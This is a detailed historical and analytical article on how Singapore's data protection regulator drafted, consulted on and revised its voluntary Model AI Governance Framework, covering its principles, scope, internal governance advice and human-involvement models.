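# Origins of Singapore's 2019 Model AI Governance Framework, First Edition

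## How the framework was drafted and launched

The Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework is a voluntary guide for companies and other bodies that use AI to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), released the first edition on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and a second edition a year later. Two principles underlie it: decisions that involve AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric, meaning that the interests of human beings come first in their design and use. The practical advice falls into four areas:

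- internal governance structures and measures;
- determining AI decision-making model (since 2020, "determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making");
- operations management;
- customer relationship management (since 2020, "stakeholder interaction and communication").

The PDPC adapted the framework from a June 2018 discussion paper. The Davos launch came less than eight months later. In between, officials took comments from other agencies, companies and a new advisory council.

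### The PDPC and the IMDA

The PDPC administers the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), Singapore's binding law on how organisations handle personal data. Under section 5 of the Act (Lawplayer, *Personal Data Protection Act 2012 s 5*), the PDPC is legally the same body as the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA). The IMDA regulates telecommunications and media, and is also responsible for developing Singapore's digital industries. Section 8, also on Lawplayer, allows the PDPC to choose its Commissioner and deputies from among public officers and IMDA employees.

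In practice, the same people hold posts at both the PDPC and the IMDA. Yeong Zee Kin, who presented the framework abroad while it was still a draft, was Deputy Commissioner of the PDPC and an Assistant Chief Executive of the IMDA, in charge of its Data Innovation and Protection Group. The arrangement continues under Denise Wong, who kept the same IMDA post when she became PDPC Commissioner on 1 April 2026, according to the PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026).

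The agency that wrote Singapore's guidance on responsible AI was also charged with getting companies to adopt AI. Its officials did not treat this as a conflict. Tan Kiat How, then Commissioner, set out the reasoning to a conference of privacy professionals on 23 July 2018 (*Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, 2018). He argued that strict data protection laws may earn a country a reputation for empowering consumers but may also put off business and stifle innovation. If the data protection authority keeps silent, however, the public may distrust the technology and be slow to adopt it. Tan believed there was "a viable middle ground", in which businesses had room to explore AI and the regulator acknowledged and addressed consumers' concerns.

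That explains why a personal data regulator took up AI. The PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) gave a narrower reason, which was that most AI in a services-driven economy would probably run in systems that process personal data. This reason covers only part of the framework, since a company can choose the wrong degree of human oversight without mishandling anyone's data. Tan's argument about trust covers the rest, but it assumes that voluntary guidance would raise public trust, and Tan offered no evidence for that in the speech.

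### Three initiatives in June 2018

The government announced its plans on 5 June 2018, at a technology event called Innovfest Unbound. IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), the fact sheet for the announcement, lists three linked initiatives:

- an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, with the former Attorney-General V.K. Rajah as chairman;
- the PDPC's discussion paper, a first sketch of a governance framework, which the council was to use to frame its deliberations;
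- a five-year research programme at the Singapore Management University (SMU), to support the council with scholarly work on the law, policy and ethics of AI and data use.

The IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funding body, had jointly run the call for proposals for the research programme. Tan described the resulting centre as independent, but its governance kept it close to government. Yeong's slides on the whole scheme, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore*, show the IMDA on the programme's executive committee, alongside the foundation, the national programme AI Singapore and the university.

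Yeong's slides also list a Regulators Roundtable on AI Governance, made up of sector regulators and public agencies, which is missing from the June list. It was meant to help agencies share practice, agree on common AI governance principles across sectors, and co-ordinate sectoral regulation "where necessary". The roundtable would supply the views of regulators, while the council would supply those of industry and consumers. The regulators' role matters to the framework's origins because S. Iswaran, the Minister for Communications and Information, traced the framework to efforts by Singapore's policy makers and regulators to agree on a common approach and a consistent set of definitions, in his foreword to the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework First Edition* (2019). By that account, the project began inside government as a way to stop each agency from writing its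 own rules with its own definitions.

In the discussion paper's acknowledgements, the PDPC thanked thirteen public-sector bodies, including the Attorney-General's Chambers, the Ministry of Health, the Land Transport Authority and an inter-agency project team on the ethics and governance of AI. It then thanked eight companies and industry groups, including Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon Web Services, as well as one doctor.

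The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, had a larger part than the other twelve. The IMDA called it "an early and active collaborator" in creating the paper. The MAS had its own committee with the financial industry on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), which was to draw on the discussion paper. The MAS published its FEAT principles for financial firms on 12 November 2018, ten weeks before the Davos launch of the PDPC's framework.

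### The Advisory Council

Iswaran announced the council's full membership on 30 August 2018. The council was to help the IMDA engage companies' ethics boards, consumer representatives and investors. The government wanted investors to consider ethics when funding AI businesses. The council was also to help the government develop ethics standards and reference frameworks, and to publish voluntary guidelines and codes of practice for industry. Yeong added another task, advising on issues that might require regulation or legislation.

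IMDA's *Council Members of the Advisory Council on the Ethical use of AI* lists the eleven members and their posts, which the table below groups by type.

| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Lawyer in private practice (chairman) | V.K. Rajah, Essex Court Chambers Duxton |
| Global technology companies | Jenni Aldrich, Google; Andreas Ebert, Microsoft; Sara Yu Siying, Alibaba |
| Investors | Amit Anand, Jungle Ventures; Chia Song Hwee, Temasek International |
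| Bank | Piyush Gupta, DBS |
| Smaller companies | Chen Wei, Social Credits; Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa, Parrot Social |
| University | Chan Heng Chee, Singapore University of Technology and Design |
| Public research infrastructure | Peter Ho, National Supercomputing Centre |

Eight of the eleven council members held posts in companies, counting the two investment firms. In announcing the names, IMDA (2018) described the members as leaders in AI, local companies keen to use it, and "advocates of social and consumer interests". The list does not show which members were the advocates, and none is listed as an officer of a consumer association. Yeong's slides describe the council's composition as "industry-led", which fits the list better.

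### A draft before the first meeting

In July Tan had said that the PDPC would work with the council over the coming months to turn the discussion paper into a model framework. By the time the council first met, the PDPC had already shared a draft with selected parties, whom it invited to comment in October and November. BSA (2018), a software industry trade association, filed its submission on 6 November. That autumn Yeong also introduced a "ready-to-use" Model AI Governance Framework at Privacy Conference 2018, the international meeting of data protection commissioners, in a session with speakers from Google and the World Economic Forum. On 16 November the PDPC held a joint working session in Singapore on "Accountable and Responsible AI" with the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data policy think tank.

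BSA had also commented on the June discussion paper, and the PDPC thanked it again in the first edition. At least two differences between those texts bear on software companies. The PDPC replaced the terms "AI Developers" and "User Companies" with "AI Solution Providers" and "Organisations", and explained at greater length who falls under each. It also said that the first edition was not intended for organisations that merely deploy an updated off-the-shelf software package that now happens to include AI. In June the PDPC had still suggested that a company using off-the-shelf machine learning could rely on the paper's account of the deployment process to understand its risks. A software association would have had reason to welcome the exclusion, but this does not prove that BSA influenced it, because the PDPC thanked its commenters without linking any change to any of them.

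The council first met on 30 November, according to *Council discusses draft framework for responsible use of AI in Singapore*, a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The launch at Davos came 54 days later. According to IMDA's short official account, *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use*, members discussed the June paper, made "many suggestions" for improving the draft framework, and called for broader consultation on it, with an updated draft to follow soon. The account does not make clear which draft the members had. The IAPP took it to be a text the PDPC had published earlier in the year, which would be the June paper rather than the version BSA had commented on.

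The dates show that the council did not sit down together and write the framework. Yeong's slides overstate the council's role by listing the Model AI Governance Framework among its "work products". The first edition is worded more carefully, stating that the PDPC proposes the framework with advice from the council.

The council may still have influenced the framework. Members had held their seats since August and could have commented individually before the council met. Three of their employers, DBS, Microsoft and Temasek International, are among the companies that the PDPC thanked for feedback. Fifty-four days is also enough time to revise a document of fewer than fifty pages. The clearest match between the council's advice and the outcome is that the council asked for wider consultation and the PDPC opened the text to the public in January. That advice may have changed little, however,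 since the IMDA had described the discussion paper as a living document from the start.

### The launch at Davos

In IMDA's *Transcript of Interview with Minister S Iswaran at the World Economic Forum* (2019), Iswaran gave two reasons for announcing the framework at Davos. First, the meeting gathers leaders of global industry and of governments, so an announcement there would underline Singapore's standing in technology policy and invite comment from abroad. Second, the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works with governments on technology policy, was a partner in developing the framework and could spread it among businesses. Iswaran also thought that other countries would see proposals from a small, open and pro-business economy like Singapore as more neutral than those from a larger power with a presumed agenda.

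The minister, Iswaran, reassured companies that the framework was "not a set of prescriptive rules" and that, because it came out of consultation with industry, they should find most of it in line with what they already thought important. But he also said that the work with industry would help to show what could eventually become rules and regulations.

The press release, IMDA (2019), presented the framework as the first in Asia to give private companies detailed and readily implementable guidance on the ethics and governance of AI. The claim depends on the word "detailed", because the MAS had already issued principles for Singapore's financial firms. On the same occasion, the IMDA, the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office and the World Economic Forum signed an agreement to work together. The IMDA and the Forum's centre had already begun closed-door discussions to collect feedback and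 practical examples from organisations. They agreed to write a paper on policy options for cross-border data flows and to develop a "measurement matrix" for the framework, which regulators and certification bodies worldwide could adapt to assess whether organisations were deploying AI responsibly.

Singapore released the framework that day as a proposal. The notice on the regulator's website, the PDPC's *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019), offered the text for both comment and pilot adoption, and asked for feedback by 30 June 2019. In the document's second chapter, the PDPC likewise "proposes for consultation" what it also calls a "ready-to-use tool", and in the conclusion it describes the framework as "by no means complete or exhaustive". Rajah, on behalf of the council, encouraged businesses to try it and said that members looked forward to reviewing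 the comments and proposing improvements for the next edition.

### Who was consulted

At least two replies came from groups other than the companies that had commented in the autumn. LawTech.Asia, an organisation that writes on law and technology, replied on 24 June with a version of the framework tailored to legal technology. Two days later the Non-Profit Working Group on AI, a volunteer group, sent the PDPC a paragraph-by-paragraph critique. Its members included AI researchers, data scientists, academics and people from two Singapore non-profits, DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG. They had met regularly for three months.

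The Non-Profit Working Group on AI also objected to how the framework was drafted. In its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), the group pointed out that the framework's acknowledgements list only corporations and trade organisations. It quoted an entry in the framework's own glossary of ethical principles that recommends giving weight to the judgments of people affected by data practices. The group argued that the PDPC should therefore seek out academics and civil society rather than wait for them to write in, and might convene citizen juries on the impact of AI.

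They were right about the list. Its nineteen entries are all companies or industry groups, including banks such as OCBC and Standard Chartered, as well as Grab, IBM and Facebook. One of them, the health technology firm UCARE.AI, also supplied the first edition's only full case study.

In the foreword, Iswaran had described a broader consultation that included "academics, industry leaders and technologists from different backgrounds and jurisdictions". Both statements can be true, because an acknowledgements page thanks those who sent feedback and need not list everyone officials spoke to. The council also included a university professor and, by the IMDA's description, people who spoke for social and consumer interests. But the foreword names no academic or university, and at Davos Iswaran spoke only of consulting industry. The evidence supports wide consultation across business sectors and,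 before that, across government. There is little evidence that the PDPC consulted academics, and the only evidence for consumers is the presence of unnamed advocates on the council. None of it shows that the PDPC sought the views of people about whom companies use AI to make decisions.

The public consultation somewhat changed the mix of organisations acknowledged. The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework Second Edition* (2020) has thirty-eight acknowledgements, twice as many as the first edition. The twenty new entries include LawTech.Asia, the Non-Profit Working Group on AI, and A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. Most of the other additions are again companies, including Apple, Google and Singtel. The list still has no consumer association.

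### The second edition and its companion guide

Singapore released the second edition on 21 January 2020, again at Davos, at a joint press conference with the Forum's centre. In the new foreword, Iswaran credited the experience of organisations that had adopted AI and the feedback Singapore had received while taking part in expert groups of the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). More than fifteen organisations had by then adopted the framework or aligned their practices with it, according to a press release that the security firm CUJO AI reposted as *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation*. They included HSBC, Visa, a polytechnic, UCARE.AI and DBS, whose chief executive sat on the council.

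The PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) records that two further documents came out with the new edition, a compendium of use cases and the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO). The IMDA and the PDPC had written the guide with the Forum's centre. Of everything released that day, the guide comes closest to the measurement matrix promised a year earlier, and it has the same partners behind it. Regulators and certification bodies were to use the matrix to assess companies, whereas companies use the guide to assess how far their own practices align with the framework. Self-assessment suits a voluntary scheme and requires less of everyone involved, but it leaves each company to judge whether it deploys AI responsibly. The January 2019 plan would have given outsiders a common standard for making that judgment.

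## The discussion paper, the two principles and the voluntary approach

Companies that assess themselves against the framework follow a structure that the PDPC first outlined in June 2018. For the first edition, the PDPC reordered that structure, shortened its explanation of the two principles and listed more problems that the text would not cover, but kept the framework voluntary.

### From four stages to four areas

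In the discussion paper, the PDPC laid out a framework in four stages. The first stage set the framework's objectives. A company should be able to explain how its AI engine works or, where it cannot, verify that the engine performs as expected and stays within set technical and ethical limits. It should know where its data came from and check it for bias. It should communicate openly with everyone involved, from developers to consumers.

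The second stage, on organisational governance measures, contained seven measures, divided between governance (oversight, risk assessment and periodic review) and operations (data accountability, repeatability, traceability and the tuning of models). The third stage, consumer relationship management, offered six more, including a policy on disclosing the use of AI, an option to opt out and a channel for requesting a review of a decision. The company weighed the likelihood and severity of harm to a customer only at the fourth stage, the decision-making and risk assessment framework, and used the result to decide how far to involve a person in its decisions.

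Most of this material reappears in the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* of January 2019, in a different order.

| Discussion paper, 2018 | First edition, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Stage 1: objectives | No area of its own; divided mainly between areas 3 and 4 |
| Stage 2: organisational governance measures, governance block | Area 1: internal governance structures and measures |
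| Stage 2: organisational governance measures, operations block | Area 3: operations management |
| Stage 3: consumer relationship management | Area 4: customer relationship management (since 2020, "stakeholder interaction and communication") |
| Stage 4: decision-making and risk assessment framework | Area 2: determining AI decision-making model (since 2020, "determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making") |

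The 2018 order was awkward because the last stage, risk assessment, was supposed to influence the two before it. A company that took the stages in order would have chosen its controls before it knew the risk. The PDPC wrote that the risk and severity of harm affect how organisations "calibrate governance and consumer management processes". In its worked example, a company finds that harm is likely and serious, so it leaves the final decision to a person and concentrates on repeatability and traceability. It may also decide to tell customers less about its internal processes, since the decision is not automated. Moving risk assessment to second place largely solved the ordering problem. Internal governance still comes first, which makes sense because a company must assign someone to assess risk.

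Operations grew the most, from one block of a longer stage to ten of the twenty-one pages on the four areas. It took in explainability and data accountability from the old first stage, while open communication moved to customer relationship management. The second area still uses the word "objectives", which referred to the aims of good governance in 2018 but in 2019 refers to the company's own commercial aims, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions. The company weighs these aims against the risks of using AI.

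### The two principles

Under the first principle in the 2018 discussion paper, any decision that AI made or helped to make should be explainable, transparent and fair, in order to earn the trust of the people affected. In 2019 the PDPC advised that organisations that use AI to make decisions should "ensure that the decision-making process is explainable, transparent and fair". The second principle changed from "AI systems, robots and decisions made using AI should be human-centric" to "AI solutions should be human-centric".

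The new wording of the first principle makes clear who has to act and applies the standard to the process behind a decision instead of the decision itself. A company can document a process more easily, but the wording leaves open whether a careful process that produces an unfair decision meets the principle.

The two texts explain the four key words as follows.

| Word | Discussion paper, 2018 | First edition, 2019 |
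|---|---|---|
| Explainable | The company can explain an automated decision, and the data behind it, to end-users and others in non-technical terms | Someone can explain how the algorithm functions and how it arrives at a particular prediction |
| Transparent | Developers, data scientists, application builders and user companies each answer for their own part, and consumers learn how and when AI affects decisions about them | No separate definition; organisations should disclose whether they use AI and, where appropriate, its role in decisions about individuals |
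| Fair | Algorithms and models have fairness "at their core", and companies avoid unintentional discrimination | No definition beside the principle; in a passage on testing, a decision is fair if it would be the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group |
| Human-centric | The design puts the individual customer or consumer "front and centre" | Human interests, including well-being and safety, are primary considerations in design, development and deployment |

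In 2018 the PDPC phrased much of this as questions for readers, such as which practices would avoid unintentional discrimination. In January 2019 it dropped the questions and conceded that "perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible to attain". It said organisations should instead strive to reflect the objectives of these principles. The concession is realistic, and the PDPC had already accepted in 2018 that companies might be unable to explain some systems, such as neural networks. But the concession sets no minimum standard, so it is hard to tell when a company has fallen short.

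The second principle lost more. In 2018 the PDPC had tied human-centricity to beneficence, or "do no harm", which it said could include four elements:

- decisions should aim to benefit individuals or help them with a task;
- decisions should not cause foreseeable harm, or should at least minimise it where necessary, when weighed against the greater good;
- companies should identify the tangible benefits to individuals and communicate them;
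- the design of AI systems and robots should avoid bodily harm and threats to safety.

A footnote specified that harm included physical, psychological, emotional and economic harm.

Only the second element returned nearly word for word, in an annex to the first edition. The PDPC compiled this annex, a glossary of ethical principles under eleven headings, from industry feedback and the work of bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Organisations may adopt its entries, which include respect for internationally recognised human rights, "where relevant and desired". The first edition kept safety in the main principle but dropped the broad definition of harm. The meaning of harm instead depends on context and varies by sector, so companies rating the severity of harm are not instructed to count emotional or psychological damage.

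The PDPC used a glossary because it did not want to propose another set of ethical principles. Several sets already existed, with a common core and some variation between cultures, jurisdictions and industries. The PDPC wanted to turn such principles into measures that businesses could adopt, and it expected each organisation to write its own set when it began to deploy AI at scale.

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI disputed this account in June 2019, replying that the framework does advocate a core set of principles but explains them too briefly to make them concrete or measurable. It asked for paragraphs on each principle, with examples, and for companies to develop metrics for explainability, transparency and fairness. It suggested that the PDPC could then monitor compliance by collecting sample data and decisions from companies. The group pointed to the MAS's FEAT document for financial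 firms, which divides each principle into parts and illustrates them.

The group was most critical of the term "human-centric". It wrote that a company could apply the label to almost any technology, including one that accurately identifies smokers' preferences and uses them to advertise cigarettes. As a test, it proposed asking what kind of AI system a well-intentioned company might build that would not be human-centric. If nobody could easily answer, the term was too vague to govern anything. The group suggested clearer alternatives, including beneficence, which the PDPC had used a year earlier and then dropped.

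The framework's own case study supports the group on this point. UCARE.AI, whose system estimates hospital bills, acknowledged possible concerns about a system that runs without human oversight, and answered that the algorithm "is designed to be human-centric". The company also described a manual override, which is a better answer. The complaint is weaker for "explainable" and "fair", because the first edition contains a usable definition of "explainable" and a test for "fair". However, these appear in the pages on operations, well away from the principles they explain.

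### Scope and exclusions

The PDPC wrote the first edition for organisations that deploy AI at scale and rely on its predictions to make decisions that affect individuals or have a significant impact on societies, markets or economies. It described the framework as algorithm-, technology- and sector-agnostic, meaning that the same baseline applies whatever the method, software or industry. A sector may add its own requirements.

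The text fits some kinds of AI better than others. The PDPC acknowledged that its advice on data might suit models built on large datasets better than simple decision trees or methods that use little data. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI said that the second area assumes AI that makes decisions, which does not describe search engines, chatbots or image generators well. The group's proposed definition of AI explicitly included content generation. Singapore produced a separate framework for generative AI in 2024. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) wrote in their article *Governing intelligence* that the need for one "somewhat undermines the generality of the Model Framework".

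The PDPC also left several matters out:

- updated off-the-shelf software that now happens to include AI;
- data sharing between organisations, on which other guides existed;
- legal liability and intellectual property;
- wider effects on society, such as those on employment, competition and unequal access to AI;
- catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI.

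The PDPC left legal liability, intellectual property and the effects of AI on society to the research centre at the Singapore Management University and to other forums. Of these, the discussion paper had expressly set aside only legal liability. Leaving these subjects to others is reasonable for a guide to company practice, since no single employer can determine how AI affects the labour market.

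The working group challenged the first and last exclusions. It argued that many organisations buy AI as a service from outside vendors and that nothing guarantees a product will behave as expected in a new use, so buyers should carry out their own checks. This objection only partly fits the text, because the PDPC excluded only packages that had gained AI through an update. A company that buys an AI service and deploys it at scale still seems to be covered. But the distinction is subtle, and a company could easily read the exclusion more broadly.

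The group wanted companies to keep up with techniques for attacking AI systems and to take precautions in proportion to the risk. The PDPC held that organisations remain responsible for the reliability and safety of their products whether or not they use AI. That responsibility applies to AI failures in general, so it does not explain why the framework should give advice on biased data but none on cyber-attacks.

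### What "voluntary" means beside the PDPA

A company may adopt the framework, adopt the parts that apply to it, or ignore it. The first edition contains no penalties and uses "should" throughout to give advice. A company that follows the framework must still comply with the PDPA and every other law that applies.

Adopting the framework brings one legal benefit. Because the framework is accountability-based, a company that has followed it will have records of how it managed risk. According to the first edition, these records can help the company demonstrate good practice in data management and protection, for instance under the PDPA. The PDPC promised no exemption or lighter treatment for adopting the framework.

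If a harmful decision does not involve a breach of data protection law, the person affected has to rely on other laws. Allen and colleagues explain that Singapore has no product liability laws, but people can sue in contract or tort, or under statutes such as the Sale of Goods Act. Laws on road traffic and health products also cover some uses of AI. All of these laws apply whether or not the company had adopted the framework.

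### The case for and against light-touch guidance

The PDPC's main reason for a voluntary approach, given in 2018, was that AI was at an early stage and "prescriptive rules that are laid down prematurely" could hinder its development or distort its direction. The PDPC hoped the paper would lead companies and trade bodies to write their own voluntary codes. It also wanted to give companies regulatory clarity. Voluntary guidance is less suited to that aim, because a company that follows it still cannot be sure what a later law will require.

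*How to address the AI Governance discussion?* (Remolina and Seah, 2019) took the same view. It is the text of a speech that Goh Yihan, director of the Singapore Management University's centre on AI and data governance, gave in Tokyo in July 2019. It describes AI as "too new and too nascent to have firm rules" and repeats Iswaran's point from Davos that working with industry would show what rules might eventually be needed.

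This is weak evidence that the approach works, because the IMDA and the National Research Foundation funded the centre with a S$4.5 million grant and parts of the speech repeat the framework's foreword almost word for word. The speech is more independent near the end, where Goh asked whether the framework was enough and warned that people could misuse technology however good the governance. He also expected governments to move beyond voluntary initiatives as they came to understand AI's long-term social consequences.

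The Non-Profit Working Group on AI gave an economic reason not to rely on companies' goodwill. The recommended measures take time and money, so a company that adopts them may lose business to rivals that rush to market without them. Each company might decline to go first, even if it would prefer a market in which everyone took precautions. The group suggested that the PDPC convene meetings where companies could show one another that they were able and willing to follow the framework. It did not ask for legislation to solve the problem.

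Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that careful companies gain customers. The PDPC stated in the first edition that the commercial risks of deploying AI are proportionate to its impact on individuals, and Remolina and Seah described a "virtuous circle" in which trust leads to wider adoption. If so, companies have a business reason to take precautions, and competition is less of a problem. But customers can reward only the care they can see, and a rejected loan applicant is unlikely to know how the bank tested its model. The working group also described harms that build up slowly, such as AI that reinforces racist standards of beauty, and the company responsible may never lose a sale over them. The argument from trust is therefore more convincing for visible consumer products than for decisions that companies make out of public view.

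Allen and colleagues, who also work at the Singapore Management University, classify the framework as "quasi-regulation", meaning that government influences what businesses do without making formal rules. They give two reasons why this may suit Singapore. Singapore is a small country that imports much of its technology, and this approach avoids a direct clash with the differing rules of the United States, the European Union and China. Its government can also legislate quickly if it sees serious harm, so waiting is less risky than it would be elsewhere.

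Their second reason depends on the government finding out about harm in time, but the first edition does not ask companies to report failures to the PDPC. Allen and colleagues also question whether voluntary compliance will provide sufficient safeguards as AI spreads, and suggest that stronger accountability measures, possibly enforceable ones, would help.

### The frameworks of 2024 and 2026

In May 2024, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA launched to develop AI testing tools with industry, completed the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI. Allen and colleagues treat it as a continuation of the first edition's soft approach. One of the new framework's nine dimensions is incident reporting, which the first edition lacked.

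The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI followed on 22 January 2026, again at Davos. It covers AI agents, which can plan and take actions for a user, such as making a payment. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presented it as guidance and a "living document". *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, confirms that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The IMDA issued an updated version in May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

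The transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots that the government launched in July 2026 are also voluntary, as Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reported. In the autumn ministers began to talk about going further. Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026) reported that Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, thought AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. By October the government was considering stronger protections for risky applications, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). That month the IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, as AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported.

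On 4 November 2026 an MP proposed a national registry of AI agents. Jasmin Lau, a Senior Minister of State, told Parliament that the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether such a registry might eventually be needed, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

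## Internal governance and the level of human involvement

Two of the framework's four areas cover choices a company makes before its AI system affects anyone. One, "internal governance structures and measures", covers who is responsible for the system. The other, "determining AI decision-making model" (renamed "determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making" in 2020), covers how much of each decision to leave to the system.

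### Who is responsible for what

In the 2019 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, the PDPC advised companies to adapt their existing management structures and to add new ones only if necessary. A company can handle the risks of AI within its enterprise risk management, the process by which it tracks threats to the whole business. It can adopt ethical considerations as corporate values and have an ethics review board manage them. Where a central body is not enough, it can also build ethics into day-to-day operational decisions.

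The PDPC called the support and participation of the board and top management "crucial", but gave them no specific task, such as approving high-risk uses. The closest it came was to recommend a reporting system that keeps "the appropriate level of management" aware of how the AI is performing. The specific tasks go to staff and departments:

- assessing and managing risks, including who is most vulnerable, how the system affects them and how to get their feedback;
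- choosing the decision-making model, and managing how the company trains and selects AI models;
- maintaining, monitoring and reviewing the models in use, and correcting them where needed;
- reviewing how the company communicates with its customers;
- making sure that staff who deal with AI systems can interpret their output.

The people who do this work need training, resources and guidance. If necessary and possible, the company can also set up a co-ordinating body with members from across the organisation. Some of the monitoring can be automatic, such as having a system report a confidence level for each prediction. When key people change jobs, the company should make sure they pass on what they know, to avoid gaps in oversight. It should also review the arrangement periodically, and whenever its structure or key personnel change significantly.

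The PDPC had already suggested clear responsibilities, reporting lines and periodic review in the 2018 discussion paper. The 2019 framework added the role of the board, staff training and the handover of knowledge. It dropped a 2018 proposal that companies set up internal checks on decisions made without any human oversight. Its internal governance measures cover the review of models but not of individual decisions, although customers may ask for a human review under the fourth area.

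The Non-Profit Working Group on AI asked for additional measures in this area. It wanted ethics training as well as technical training, because engineers often do not learn to think about the social effects of their work. It also proposed more diversity in hiring and promotion, and a confidential channel for employees to report misuse of AI, with protection against reprisals.

In the 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, the PDPC widened the advice on training. Staff who work directly with models may need to learn to detect bias, and others, such as salespeople who use an AI product, should know enough about its limits to alert an expert. The PDPC did not add a confidential reporting channel to the internal governance guidance. It also softened the wording from saying in 2019 that organisations "should include some or all" of the listed features to saying in 2020 that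 they "may wish to consider" them.

The company examples added in 2020 are more specific than the framework's advice. Mastercard, for example, gives each proposed use of AI an initial risk score. High-risk projects go to a governance council, whose members include the chief data officer, the chief privacy officer and the chief information security officer. Low-risk projects go ahead without review. The framework itself doesn't specify who should decide or what should trigger their involvement.

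### From objectives to a decision-making model

The second area is a method for deciding how closely people should oversee an AI system. The PDPC did not number the steps, and it described the process as iterative, but they run roughly as follows:

1. State the commercial objectives of using AI.
2. Weigh them against the risks, guided by the company's values.
3. Rate the probability and severity of harm to an individual.
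4. Choose a decision-making model.
5. Document the process in a risk impact assessment, and keep a response plan in case efforts to reduce the risks fail.
6. Review the assessment periodically.

Corporate values matter at the second step because the PDPC expected them to reflect the norms of the places where a company operates. Advertisements for gaming may be acceptable in one country but not in another. Risks also vary by use within a country. The PDPC thought recommending products in an online mall might carry less risk than offering algorithmic trading to sophisticated investors. A company can depart from its values if it does so consciously and documents its reasons. A company is therefore bound by its values only as far as it wants to be, though the written record could help a regulator or customer who later challenges the decision.

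The Non-Profit Working Group on AI was more concerned about the first step. It warned that an AI system can do harm while meeting a badly specified objective. One example was an Amazon recruiting tool, which learned from the résumés of a mostly male applicant pool and came to favour men. The group wanted companies to judge success by more than money or time saved, and to list the categories of people they would try not to discriminate against.

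### Three decision-making models

The PDPC adapted its three models from "The Scored Society", a 2014 law review article by Citron and Pasquale on due process for automated predictions. The first edition defines them as follows:

- Human-in-the-loop: the AI only gives recommendations or input, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, but makes the final decision. The system has to provide enough information for that decision, such as the factors it used and their weighting.
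- Human-over-the-loop: a person can adjust the parameters while the algorithm is running. A satellite navigation system offers several routes, and the driver picks one and can change the parameters on the way, for example because of congestion.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the AI has full control and nobody can override it. An online shop's system may suggest products to customers automatically, based on their demographic and behavioural profiles.

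The definition of human-over-the-loop changed with each text.

| Text | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Discussion paper, 2018 | Chooses an action, then relies on the system to suggest ways of carrying it out |
| First edition, 2019 | Adjusts parameters while the algorithm runs |
| Second edition, 2020 | Monitors or supervises, and can take over when something unexpected or undesirable happens, such as a model failure; can also adjust parameters |

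The PDPC kept satellite navigation as its example throughout. It suited the 2018 definition well, since the driver chose the destination and the system suggested how to get there. It suits the later definitions less well because, if the driver picks the route, the system only makes recommendations, which sounds like human-in-the-loop. The PDPC came close to saying so elsewhere in the first edition, writing that the user of a navigation system "makes the decision on which route to take".

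The 2020 definition is the most useful of the three because it covers systems that work too fast for a person to approve each decision but still need someone watching. The PDPC's compendium of use cases has a better example. Ngee Ann Polytechnic used AI to select applicants for interview, and lecturers then read the applications the system had not selected, so that no deserving student missed out. The polytechnic called this human-over-the-loop. The system could review the written applications in two hours, compared with 470 hours for staff, but the three schools involved saved only 135 hours after accounting for the manual review.

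The definition of human-out-of-the-loop became stricter in 2019, when the PDPC specified that a human could not override the system. The 2018 discussion paper had described such systems as "usually" making automated decisions from a preset range of scenarios, and had stressed the handling of exceptions. Its example was a cleaning robot that plans its own path around "no-go zones" set by people.

### The probability-severity matrix

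A company chooses between the models using a two-by-two grid of the probability and severity of the harm its decision could cause an individual. It rates each as high or low, then uses the result to work out how much human involvement the decision needs.

The PDPC left most of the risk rating to the company's judgement. It did not define harm. It also did not explain how to calculate probability and severity, since a wrong diagnosis does different harm from a wrong clothing recommendation. The first edition sets no threshold between high and low and does not require anyone outside the company to check the ratings. This makes the matrix usable in any sector, but it also means that a company hoping to save money by automating a decision rates the risk of doing so itself.

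The matrix also has no place for risks that appear only at group level, though the PDPC described such risks a few paragraphs earlier. If enough investors follow the same stock recommendation algorithm, for example, they may make the whole market more volatile. A company that rates the harm to one investor at a time could easily miss this.

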